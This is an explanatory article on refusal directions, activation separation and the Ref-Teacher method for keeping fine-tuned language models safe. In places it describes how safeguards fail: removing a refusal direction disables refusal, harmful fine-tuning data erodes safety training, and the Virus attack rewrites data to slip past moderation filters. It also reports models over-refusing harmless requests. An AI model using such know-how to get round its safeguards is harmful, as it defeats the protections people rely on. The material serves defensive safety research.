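# Training language models to separate harmful from harmless activations, and how this can distort their internal representations

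## What harmful and harmless activations are, and what it means to separate them

Some methods for making language models safer act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as well as on the text it produces. Standard safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the model until it gives those refusals. Separation methods also require harmful and harmless requests to produce activations that are far apart. Developers hope that such a model will refuse harmful requests more reliably, and that they can use the gap to detect those requests. But the model's other abilities depend on the same activations, so pushing them apart too strongly can make the model refuse harmless requests, lose skills or write incoherent text. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits the strength of this push to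 avoid "corrupting internal representations".

### Activations, fine-tuning and LoRA

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, often of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through dozens of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

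$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since later layers read what earlier layers added, a change at layer 15 alters the input to every later layer, including layers that have nothing to do with safety.

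Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The training algorithm computes a loss, a number that falls as the model does better, and repeatedly adjusts the weights (the network's learned numbers) to lower it. For text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. In this technique, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training learns only a correction to it:

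$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

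A low-rank correction can still be large, because the rank limits the number of directions in which the correction can move a layer's output, but not how far. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two kinds of training leave weight matrices with very different structure.

### The difference of means

To talk about harmful and harmless activations being "apart", one needs a way to say in which direction. Most of this literature takes the average activation over a set of harmful prompts, at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the average over a set of harmless prompts:

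$$r = \frac{1}{N_{\text{harmful}}}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{harmless}}}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} x.$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Three harmful prompts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three harmless prompts give (1, 0), (2, −2) and (0, −1), with mean (1, −1). The difference of means is $r = (4, 3)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.8, 0.6)$.

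Researchers commonly score a prompt against this direction in two ways. The projection $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length, so it depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

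| Prompt | Activation | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| Harmful | (5, 3) | 5.8 | 0.99 |
| Harmful | (6, 2) | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | (2, −2) | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | (0, −1) | −0.6 | −0.60 |

The harmless prompt at (1, 0) has a short activation that points in roughly the same direction as the harmful cluster, so it is far from the cluster by projection but close to it by cosine similarity. A loss based on projection will therefore act on different prompts from a loss based on cosine similarity.

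A linear probe is a classifier that also scores activations with a weighted sum, but it learns the weights from labelled examples. Researchers often grade probes and directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both AUROCs in the table reach 1, so pulling the clusters further apart could not raise them.

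A direction can also reach a high AUROC without tracking harmfulness if the harmful prompts in a dataset share vocabulary or sentence structure. For this reason, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* describes AUROC on familiar data as often misleading without carefully built tests on unfamiliar data. The difference of means has the same problem because it picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets. In experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the raw difference of means absorbed the topics and dates of the questions, while a trained probe concentrated on the opening words of a refusal. Those refusals were admissions of not knowing, so the finding may not carry over to safety refusals, but the difference of means can pick up incidental differences in any dataset.

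### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues asked whether such a direction controls behaviour or merely correlates with it. Chat models wrap a user's request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and each of those template tokens. Each difference was a candidate direction. Using 32 more prompts of each kind, they picked the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

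Adding the direction means replacing $x$ with $x + r$ at the layer $r$ came from. In the toy example, this moves the harmless mean (1, −1) to the harmful mean (5, 2). Removing the direction means subtracting the projection of $x$ onto $r$ at every layer and token, which gives $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$. Both toy means then land on the same point, (0.84, −1.12).

The team tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the direction was removed, they refused far less often and produced unsafe text. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

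This is good causal evidence that the direction matters for refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety kinds. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each able to mediate refusal. A method that separates prompts along one vector may therefore leave other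 directions that mediate refusal unchanged.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether their direction represented refusal itself or a concept like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by reading the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template. The model has the full request available at both tokens. The team explains in the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that they made this comparison because deleting the template tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that part of the decision to refuse happens at those tokens.

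Prompts that a model gets wrong help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which cluster each fell into. At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests clustered with other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests with other harmless ones. At the end of the template, each group clustered according to whether the model had accepted or refused it. So the difference of means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

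Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusal alone doesn't show how the two directions differ. The prompt therefore also included a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

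The second half of this result is less convincing than the first, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. Adding the refusal direction also changed the answer about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which hardly suggests that the model now represented bombs as safe. Replying to a reader under the forum post, the researchers accepted the more modest interpretation that the direction triggers words of refusal and may not represent the act of declining to answer.

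The similarity between the two directions also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B they are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. The choice of layer and token therefore determines whether a method separates requests by their content or by the reply the model is about to give.

### The loss, and the reasons for wanting separation

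Most of the methods fit one general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The task loss is usually cross-entropy on the replies that the developer wants. The separation penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$ falls as harmful and harmless activations move apart, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much it contributes to the total loss. The retain term rises when activations or outputs on harmless inputs depart from those of the original model. Some methods omit this term. Ham and colleagues, for example, rely on helpful replies in the training data to preserve harmless behaviour. Chua and colleagues give the retain term the largest weight because they consider capability the easiest thing for fine-tuning to damage.

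The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the form of the penalty. Cosine similarity ranges only from −1 to 1, whereas a squared distance between activations may reach the thousands, so a weight of 0.1 can be mild in one method and overwhelming in another. A penalty that only rewards distance can always be reduced by pushing the activations further apart, but a penalty of $\max(0, m - \text{distance})$ stays at zero once the distance reaches the margin $m$. A margin of 4 would have no effect on the toy clusters, since their means are already 5 apart.

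One reason to separate harmful from harmless activations is to make refusals clearer. If borderline requests sit between the clusters, moving the clusters apart might leave fewer cases in doubt. Another reason is to filter training data. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data need to catch harmful examples in it. To do this, Ham and colleagues discard any prompt whose cosine similarity with the separating direction exceeds a threshold. Their filter caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts. It let through 97.7% of harmless school mathematics problems, but only 77% of the more varied requests in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

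The third reason is resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests. A wider gap between harmful and harmless activations should be harder for an attacker to close. Chua and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both before the model has produced a word. *Bleeding Pathways* reports that the hidden states of safe and harmful responses become harder to tell apart as a reply goes on.

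Detection alone, though, is a weak reason to retrain a model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters of an unmodified Qwen2 model, and it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this task. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), also uses linear probes on an unmodified model and outperforms open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. If developers can detect harmfulness this well in an unmodified model, separation training is justified only if it improves the model's behaviour or makes detection work in conditions where the original signal fails.

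### Distortion and how to measure it

Distortion is a change in the representation that harms behaviour the training should have left unchanged. Separation training moves activations on purpose, so a change alone is not distortion. The definition involves both the network's internal representation and its behaviour, and no single measurement covers both.

The most direct internal measure is activation drift, the average distance between the original and the fine-tuned model's activations on the same harmless text. It captures the size of a change but not its direction, which can matter far more. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from every activation in each of 13 models, which disabled refusal and left most other abilities nearly intact. A change of the same size along another direction might have ruined the models' arithmetic.

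One can also measure whether the activations have collapsed into fewer dimensions. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the ratio $(\sum \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$ gives an effective number of dimensions. It is 4 when four axes each have a variance of 4, and about 1.5 when the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1. A low value may mean that distinctions between inputs have been lost, but successful separation also lowers it. Moving two equal clusters from 5 to 20 units apart raises the variance between them from 6.25 to 100, even if the arrangement within each cluster stays the same. The ratio is therefore more informative when computed on harmless prompts alone.

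Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares outputs. For the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the new model's $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree. If the original gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the new model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Researchers use it as a retain term as well as a test. Averaged over a long passage, it can hide a large change at one decisive token, such as the first word of a reply, where an answer can turn into a refusal. It also compares the models on a fixed text, so it does not show how errors build up when the new model writes its own.

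Benchmark results are easier to interpret, but benchmarks are also easier to pass. After Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-3 70B's weights, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracies, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and TruthfulQA scores fell for every model they edited. A developer who had run only MMLU would have missed this drop. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence that a model can still write a coherent page, and the researchers considered each of their own coherence measures flawed in some way. Instruction-following tests come closer because the model writes a full reply, which is checked against explicit requirements such as length or format, though a reply can meet them all and still be wrong.

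Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The measured rate depends largely on the choice of prompts, since a model may answer every plain request and still refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Interpreting the rate also requires the refusal rate on harmful requests, because the two can rise together. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of their refusal directions, both rates rose. The comparison of models in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) shows the same trade-off. Qwen2-VL refused the most requests of both kinds, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the most of both. A test that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would also give an over-refusal rate of zero to a model that answers everything with gibberish.

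## The Ref-Teacher: pulling harmful and harmless prompts to opposite ends of one direction

Ham and colleagues designed the Ref-Teacher for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. It is a language model that learns to refuse harmful requests and, in the same training run, to produce activations that point in opposite directions for harmful and harmless prompts. It screens the customer's data and supplies example refusals while the company trains a second model, the student, which is the only one of the two that the customer uses. The group published the method in June 2025 under the name ReFT and revised the paper in August 2026.

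### Why customers' data can undo safety training

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads pairs of prompts and replies, and the company trains a model on them, so the customer needs no expertise or hardware. But fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever replies the data contain. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary training step combines the gradients (the weight changes that would lower the loss) from every example in a batch. If some examples pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, each step also moves the model towards complying with such requests. The customer may have planted these examples or included them by accident.

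A few harmful examples in the fine-tuning data are enough to make a safety-trained model give more harmful replies. Nguyen and colleagues measured the harmful score, the percentage of a model's replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judges harmful. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 clean examples, its harmful score was about 2%. The score was about 11% when 50 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and about 28% when 250 were.

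Fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chat model, on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and its harmful score rose from 18.7 to 33.0. When 10% of the data were harmful, the score reached 75.2. The model solved about 70% of test problems in both cases, so testing only its mathematics would not have revealed the loss of safety.

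The Ref-Teacher paper assumes that the company has 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful replies, and doesn't know whether a customer's data contain anything harmful. It also assumes that no safety-trained model is available, so both teacher and student start as a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse.

### The teacher's loss

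The company trains the teacher, through a LoRA adapter, on the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}.$$

The alignment term is ordinary cross-entropy $\ell$, with helpful replies as the targets for harmless prompts and refusals as the targets for harmful ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(x_i^{\text{harmless}}, y_i^{\text{helpful}}\big) + \ell\big(x_i^{\text{harmful}}, y_i^{\text{refusal}}\big)\Big].$$

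The separation penalty uses $f(x)$, the activation at one chosen layer for the last token of the query, and $r$, the difference of means at that point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big|1 + \cos\big(f(x_i^{\text{harmless}}), r\big)\big| + \big|1 - \cos\big(f(x_i^{\text{harmful}}), r\big)\big|\Big].$$

Ham and colleagues call $r$ the refusal feature, but they read it at the end of the query, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction. Depending on how the template formats the prompt, the Ref-Teacher may therefore separate prompts more by harmfulness than by refusal.

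Cosine similarity can't go below −1 or above 1, so the absolute values never come into play. The penalty is simply 2 minus the average gap between the harmful and harmless similarities. It has no margin and reaches zero only when every harmful prompt sits at exactly +1 and every harmless prompt at exactly −1. The push does weaken near the ends, because the gradient of the cosine with respect to an activation $x$ has length

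$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad c = \cos(x, r).$$

At $c = 0.99$ the push is about 14% as strong as it is at right angles, for an activation of the same length.

Much of this force acts on harmless prompts. In the toy clusters from the previous section, the three harmful prompts have similarities above 0.9 and contribute 0.14 to the sum, while the three harmless ones contribute 3.34. Real models can show a milder version of this imbalance. At layer 18 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average similarity was 0.42 for harmful prompts and 0.16 for harmless ones, so the harmful prompts were 0.58 from their target and the harmless prompts were 1.16 from theirs. Without a retain term in the loss, nothing directly limits how far the harmless activations move.

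An activation with similarity $c$ to $r$ has a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length in all the other directions combined. At exactly −1, that fraction is zero, so a request for a poem and a request for tax advice would differ, at that layer and token, only in the length of their activations. The model might still answer both, since later layers can use attention to read the earlier tokens of the request, which the penalty doesn't directly constrain. But it would have lost one place to store what the request was about, which is one concrete way to read the paper's warning about corrupted representations. The researchers set λ to 0.1, the best of the weights they tried.

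### Recomputing the direction during training

Arditi and colleagues extracted their direction from models that had already learned to refuse. A base model has not, so the teacher has to find its direction while it trains:

1. The training program draws a small batch of harmful prompts and another of harmless prompts, and adds both to a store.
2. Once the store holds a set number of harmful prompts, the program runs all the stored prompts through the current model, takes their difference of means as the new direction and empties the store.
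3. It computes the alignment term. If a direction exists, it adds λ times the separation penalty.
4. It updates the LoRA weights and draws the next batches.

Until the store first fills up, there is no direction and the penalty stays off. Ham and colleagues consider the direction unreliable at that stage. With this scheme, the company doesn't have to train an aligned model, extract its direction and then train again.

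Every weight update changes the activations, and therefore the difference between the harmful and harmless means. If the direction is out of date, training pulls prompts along a line that may no longer be where the two groups differ most. Recomputing the direction often keeps it current, but each estimate then averages fewer prompts and is noisier. In the appendix to the first version of their paper, Ham and colleagues varied the interval between recomputations and measured the student's harmful score and its fine-tuning accuracy (its accuracy on the customer's task). The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 10% of the customer's data were harmful.

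| Prompts of each kind per update | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 47.8 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 46.8 |

The shortest interval did best, which suggests that an up-to-date direction matters more than a precise one, but the evidence is thin. The difference in harmful score is 7 replies in 1,000. Varying the filter's threshold moved accuracy between 46.2% and 49.0% with no clear trend, so an accuracy gap of about two points may be noise. Longer intervals also delay the penalty. With 5,000 harmful prompts and an interval of 1,000, the first fifth of the first pass through the data has no separation penalty. Longer intervals may therefore have done worse because the direction was outdated or because the model trained less with the penalty, and the test can't separate the two effects.

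The penalty probably also stabilises the direction $r$ that it targets, because pulling the two groups apart along $r$ makes the next difference of means point more nearly along $r$. If so, the earliest directions have a lasting influence, and so do any incidental differences between the two datasets that they capture. The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so the two may differ in style as well as harmfulness.

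### How well the teacher tells prompts apart

The group compared the trained teacher with the Llama3-8B base model it started from and with Llama3-8B-Instruct. For each model, they computed a direction, scored harmful BeaverTails prompts and harmless prompts by cosine similarity to that direction, and chose the threshold that gave the highest total accuracy. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, GSM8K, SST2 (film reviews to label as positive or negative) and AG News (news stories to sort by topic).

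| Harmless prompts from | Base model (%) | Instruct model (%) | Ref-Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 82.4 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| GSM8K | 97.7 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| SST2 | 61.3 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| AG News | 93.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Training the teacher clearly sharpened the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts on Alpaca and SST2. On mathematics and news, ordinary safety training had already produced nearly all of the separation. The teacher's harmless training prompts also came from Alpaca, so its 99.8% on that dataset is a result on a familiar kind of data. Choosing a separate threshold for every model and dataset makes all three models look better than they would in practice, because a company wouldn't have the labels for its customers' prompts that it would need to choose those thresholds.

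High accuracy doesn't require similarities near ±1. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had no separation training, layer 18 gave 99.2% accuracy with an average gap of only 0.26 between harmful and harmless similarities. The loss pushes the gap toward 2, nearly eight times as large. Training with a much weaker penalty, or one with a margin, might separate these prompts just as accurately.

The teacher comes close to the extremes. On AG News, the best threshold was −0.99, and all 500 harmless prompts fell below it. At the measured layer and token, each prompt's activation had at most about 14% of its length in directions other than $r$. Customers never talk to the teacher, so this drastic change on harmless text could harm them only through the teacher's filtering or its example refusals.

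When the teacher screened customers' data, it recognised only 77.0% of AlpacaEval prompts as harmless, compared with 95.3% of SST2 prompts and 99.9% of AG News prompts. The first version selected a threshold of 0.9, so the filter rejected a prompt only if its representation pointed almost directly towards the harmful end of the line. The teacher had placed the rejected 23% of AlpacaEval prompts with the harmful ones, and a slightly higher threshold would not obviously have let them through. The penalty that pushes prompts away from the middle of the line also pushes misclassified prompts towards the wrong end, which makes the teacher's mistakes look confident.

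In the classification test, every harmless SST2 prompt had a similarity below −0.92, yet the filter later rejected 4.7% of SST2 prompts as harmful. The two tests must have differed, perhaps in prompt formatting. If formatting alone can move a film review from the harmless end of the direction to the harmful end, the filter is more fragile than its accuracy suggests.

### From teacher to student

Once trained, the teacher is frozen. The student starts from the base model and learns from the customer's data and the company's safety data at the same time. Ham and colleagues give its loss as

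$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{user}}}\sum_{i}\omega_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i) + \alpha T^2\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{safety}}}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher},i}\,\big\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student},i}\big).$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is 0 if the prompt's similarity to $r$ exceeds the threshold and 1 otherwise. A weight of 0 removes the prompt from the task loss, so the student never learns from the reply paired with it.

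The other term is distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. A written refusal gives the student one correct next token at each position, while the teacher gives a soft label, a probability for every token, so the student also learns that "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" might all be reasonable ways to begin. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens both models' probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. The company reuses the teacher's training prompts because the teacher's replies to those are the most reliable.

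In the first version's tests, $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 cut accuracy on the mathematics task from 49.0% to 40.5%. Raising $T$ to 5 increased the harmful score from 0.5 to 12.8, which the researchers attribute to the student following the teacher less closely.

When the filter rejects a harmless prompt, the customer loses a training example, but the student doesn't learn to refuse. With AlpacaEval as the task, the student scored 34.6%, compared with 32.7% for plain fine-tuning, even though the filter discarded almost a quarter of the harmless examples. The test had only 122 prompts, so the difference is two or three answers, but there is no sign of serious damage.

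A student can also avoid inheriting much worse faults from its teacher. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a safety teacher that refused nearly all of AlpacaEval's 805 harmless instructions, yet the student distilled from it did not over-refuse for any of the four models tested. SafeSteer makes its teacher by steering activations and uses its own distillation procedure, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the Ref-Teacher, but it does show that distortion in a teacher need not carry over to the model people use.

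### The results, and how much separation contributes

For the plain fine-tuning baseline in the main comparison, the researchers trained the Llama3-8B base model on all 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from the customer. Several rival defences modify one of these two stages. Booster changes the safety training so that a training step towards harmful replies has less effect. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data while limiting how far the weights drift.

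| Method | Harmful score, 0% harmful data | 10% | 30% | 50% | Average harmful score | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| Booster | 2.3 | 5.9 | 65.1 | 75.0 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| SafeInstruct | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 | 20.4 | 37.8 |
| Ref-Teacher | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 47.0 |

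The Ref-Teacher's harmful score barely changes with the share of harmful data. In the first version, it was 1.3 when all the customer's data were harmful, compared with 76.7 for plain fine-tuning. LDIFS, a method that penalises changes in activations, had the next-lowest average harmful score at 6.7, but the model trained with it solved only 16.4% of the mathematics problems. The Ref-Teacher also kept harmful scores at 1.3 or below on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B.

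Yet most of the improvement is possible without a teacher. Ham and colleagues also trained the base model on the customer's data and 1,000 safety examples together, with no filter and no soft labels. This variant averaged a harmful score of 3.1 and an accuracy of 46.5%, about 94% of the Ref-Teacher's gain over plain fine-tuning on both measures. The paper reports two harmful scores for this variant when half the data are harmful, 7.3 in the main results and 15.7 in an earlier comparison. If its average is 5.7, as in the earlier comparison, the variant would still achieve 87% of the Ref-Teacher's reduction in harmful score.

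Teaching safety and the customer's task at the same time, starting from base weights, therefore helps most. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to gradient conflict, where the update that helps the task points against the update that helps safety. They found such conflicts in 35% of gradients when they trained the base model on both kinds of clean data, and in 46% when half the customer's data were harmful. The two-stage models had conflicts in fewer than 5% of gradients but were less safe and less accurate, so the frequency of conflict does not reliably predict which method will work better.

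Giving existing methods the same teacher helps show where the gain in accuracy comes from. Adding the teacher's filter and soft labels to plain fine-tuning of an already aligned model cut the harmful score from 16.7 to 1.1, but raised accuracy only from 40.6% to 42.1%. Starting from the base model with the same filter and labels gave an accuracy of 49.0%. Booster with the teacher reached a harmful score of 1.9 and an accuracy of 43.8%. So the teacher can make these other methods safe, but the extra accuracy comes mainly from starting with the base model's weights.

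Even that advantage holds only if no good aligned model is available. The aligned weights in these comparisons came from LoRA training on 10,000 examples. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had far more thorough instruction training, solved about 70% of the mathematics problems after plain fine-tuning in *Jailbreak to Protect*. A company that already has such a model has little reason to go back to base weights for a task like this.

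The teacher's own contribution is clearest when much of the data is harmful, and filtering appears to account for most of it. The first version tested each part separately with 10% harmful data:

| Parts used | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Distillation only | 8.9 | 46.6 |
| Filtering only | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| Both | 0.5 | 49.0 |

The size of this effect is uncertain because the ablation results changed between versions. The August 2026 version reports a harmful score of 2.0, rather than 14.0, for what looks like the same set-up as "neither" at the same share of harmful data. The filter is essential at this level of contamination if 14.0 is right, but it had little harm left to remove if 2.0 is right.

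Good filtering is also possible without a separation penalty. Nguyen and colleagues compare how likely the model finds the customer's reply with how likely it finds a stock refusal:

$$s(x, y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}.$$

A safety-trained model gives harmful pairs low scores, and the training program converts each batch's scores into weights so that low-scoring examples count for less. With 20% harmful data and a Llama 2 model that already had special safety training, adding these weights cut the harmful score from 13.0 to 4.4, while accuracy fell from 16.0% to 13.8%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the Ref-Teacher, and we can't rank the two methods because the models differ too much. Their weights also depend on the model's replies, so the method doesn't require harmful and harmless activations to lie at opposite ends of one direction.

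The most relevant evidence for separation itself comes from experiments that replaced the Ref-Teacher. With Llama Guard 3 as the teacher, the student had a harmful score of 7.4 and an accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 0.5 and 49.0% with the Ref-Teacher. Ham and colleagues attribute the weaker results of such substitutes to less accurate classification. They may be right, but Llama Guard was built to give verdicts rather than refusals, so its soft labels could be the cause instead. When Llama3-8B-Instruct was both teacher and starting model, the harmful score fell only from 18.7 to 13.9. Here too there is another explanation, since the student was learning refusals from a model that often failed to refuse.

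Relying on one direction also gives attackers a target. The researchers acknowledge that an attack designed to disrupt the teacher's refusal feature could compromise the student's safety. Nguyen and colleagues describe an existing attack, Virus, that rewrites harmful training data to get past moderation filters. The Ref-Teacher's student resisted jailbreaks written for another model well, with harmful scores of 6.0 and 0.9 on two automated attacks, but those attacks targeted the finished student rather than the filter.

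Testing separation directly would require training two teachers on the same data, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing their students. The first version's sweep over λ comes close, but its lowest value is 0.05, so it includes no teacher trained without the penalty.

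## What the weight of the penalty does

*Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Ref-Teacher paper, warns that too large a penalty weight λ may give the teacher "undesirable internal representations" and even make its replies incomprehensible. An appendix adds that too small a weight may leave the teacher less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The geometry of cosine similarity gives good reason to take the warning about large weights seriously, but the paper's experiment with λ barely tests it.

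### How the penalty turns an activation

The penalty depends on an activation $x$ only through $c$, its cosine similarity with the direction $r$. Writing $\hat{x}$ for $x$ divided by its length,

$$c = \hat{r}\cdot\hat{x}, \qquad \nabla_x c = \frac{\hat{r} - c\,\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Subtracting $c\,\hat{x}$ removes the part of $\hat{r}$ that points along $x$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $x$. This is expected, since stretching an activation doesn't change its cosine similarity with anything. By Pythagoras, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\lVert x\rVert$, so the push is weaker for long activations and for those that point nearly along $\hat{r}$ or nearly opposite to it.

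The harmless toy activation (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.80 to $r$, and the gradient of $c$ there is (0, 0.6). One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the activation to (1, −0.3) and lowers its similarity to 0.59. A step with the same learning rate lowers the similarity of the longer harmless activation (2, −2) only from 0.14 to 0.08, although that activation starts almost at right angles to $r$.

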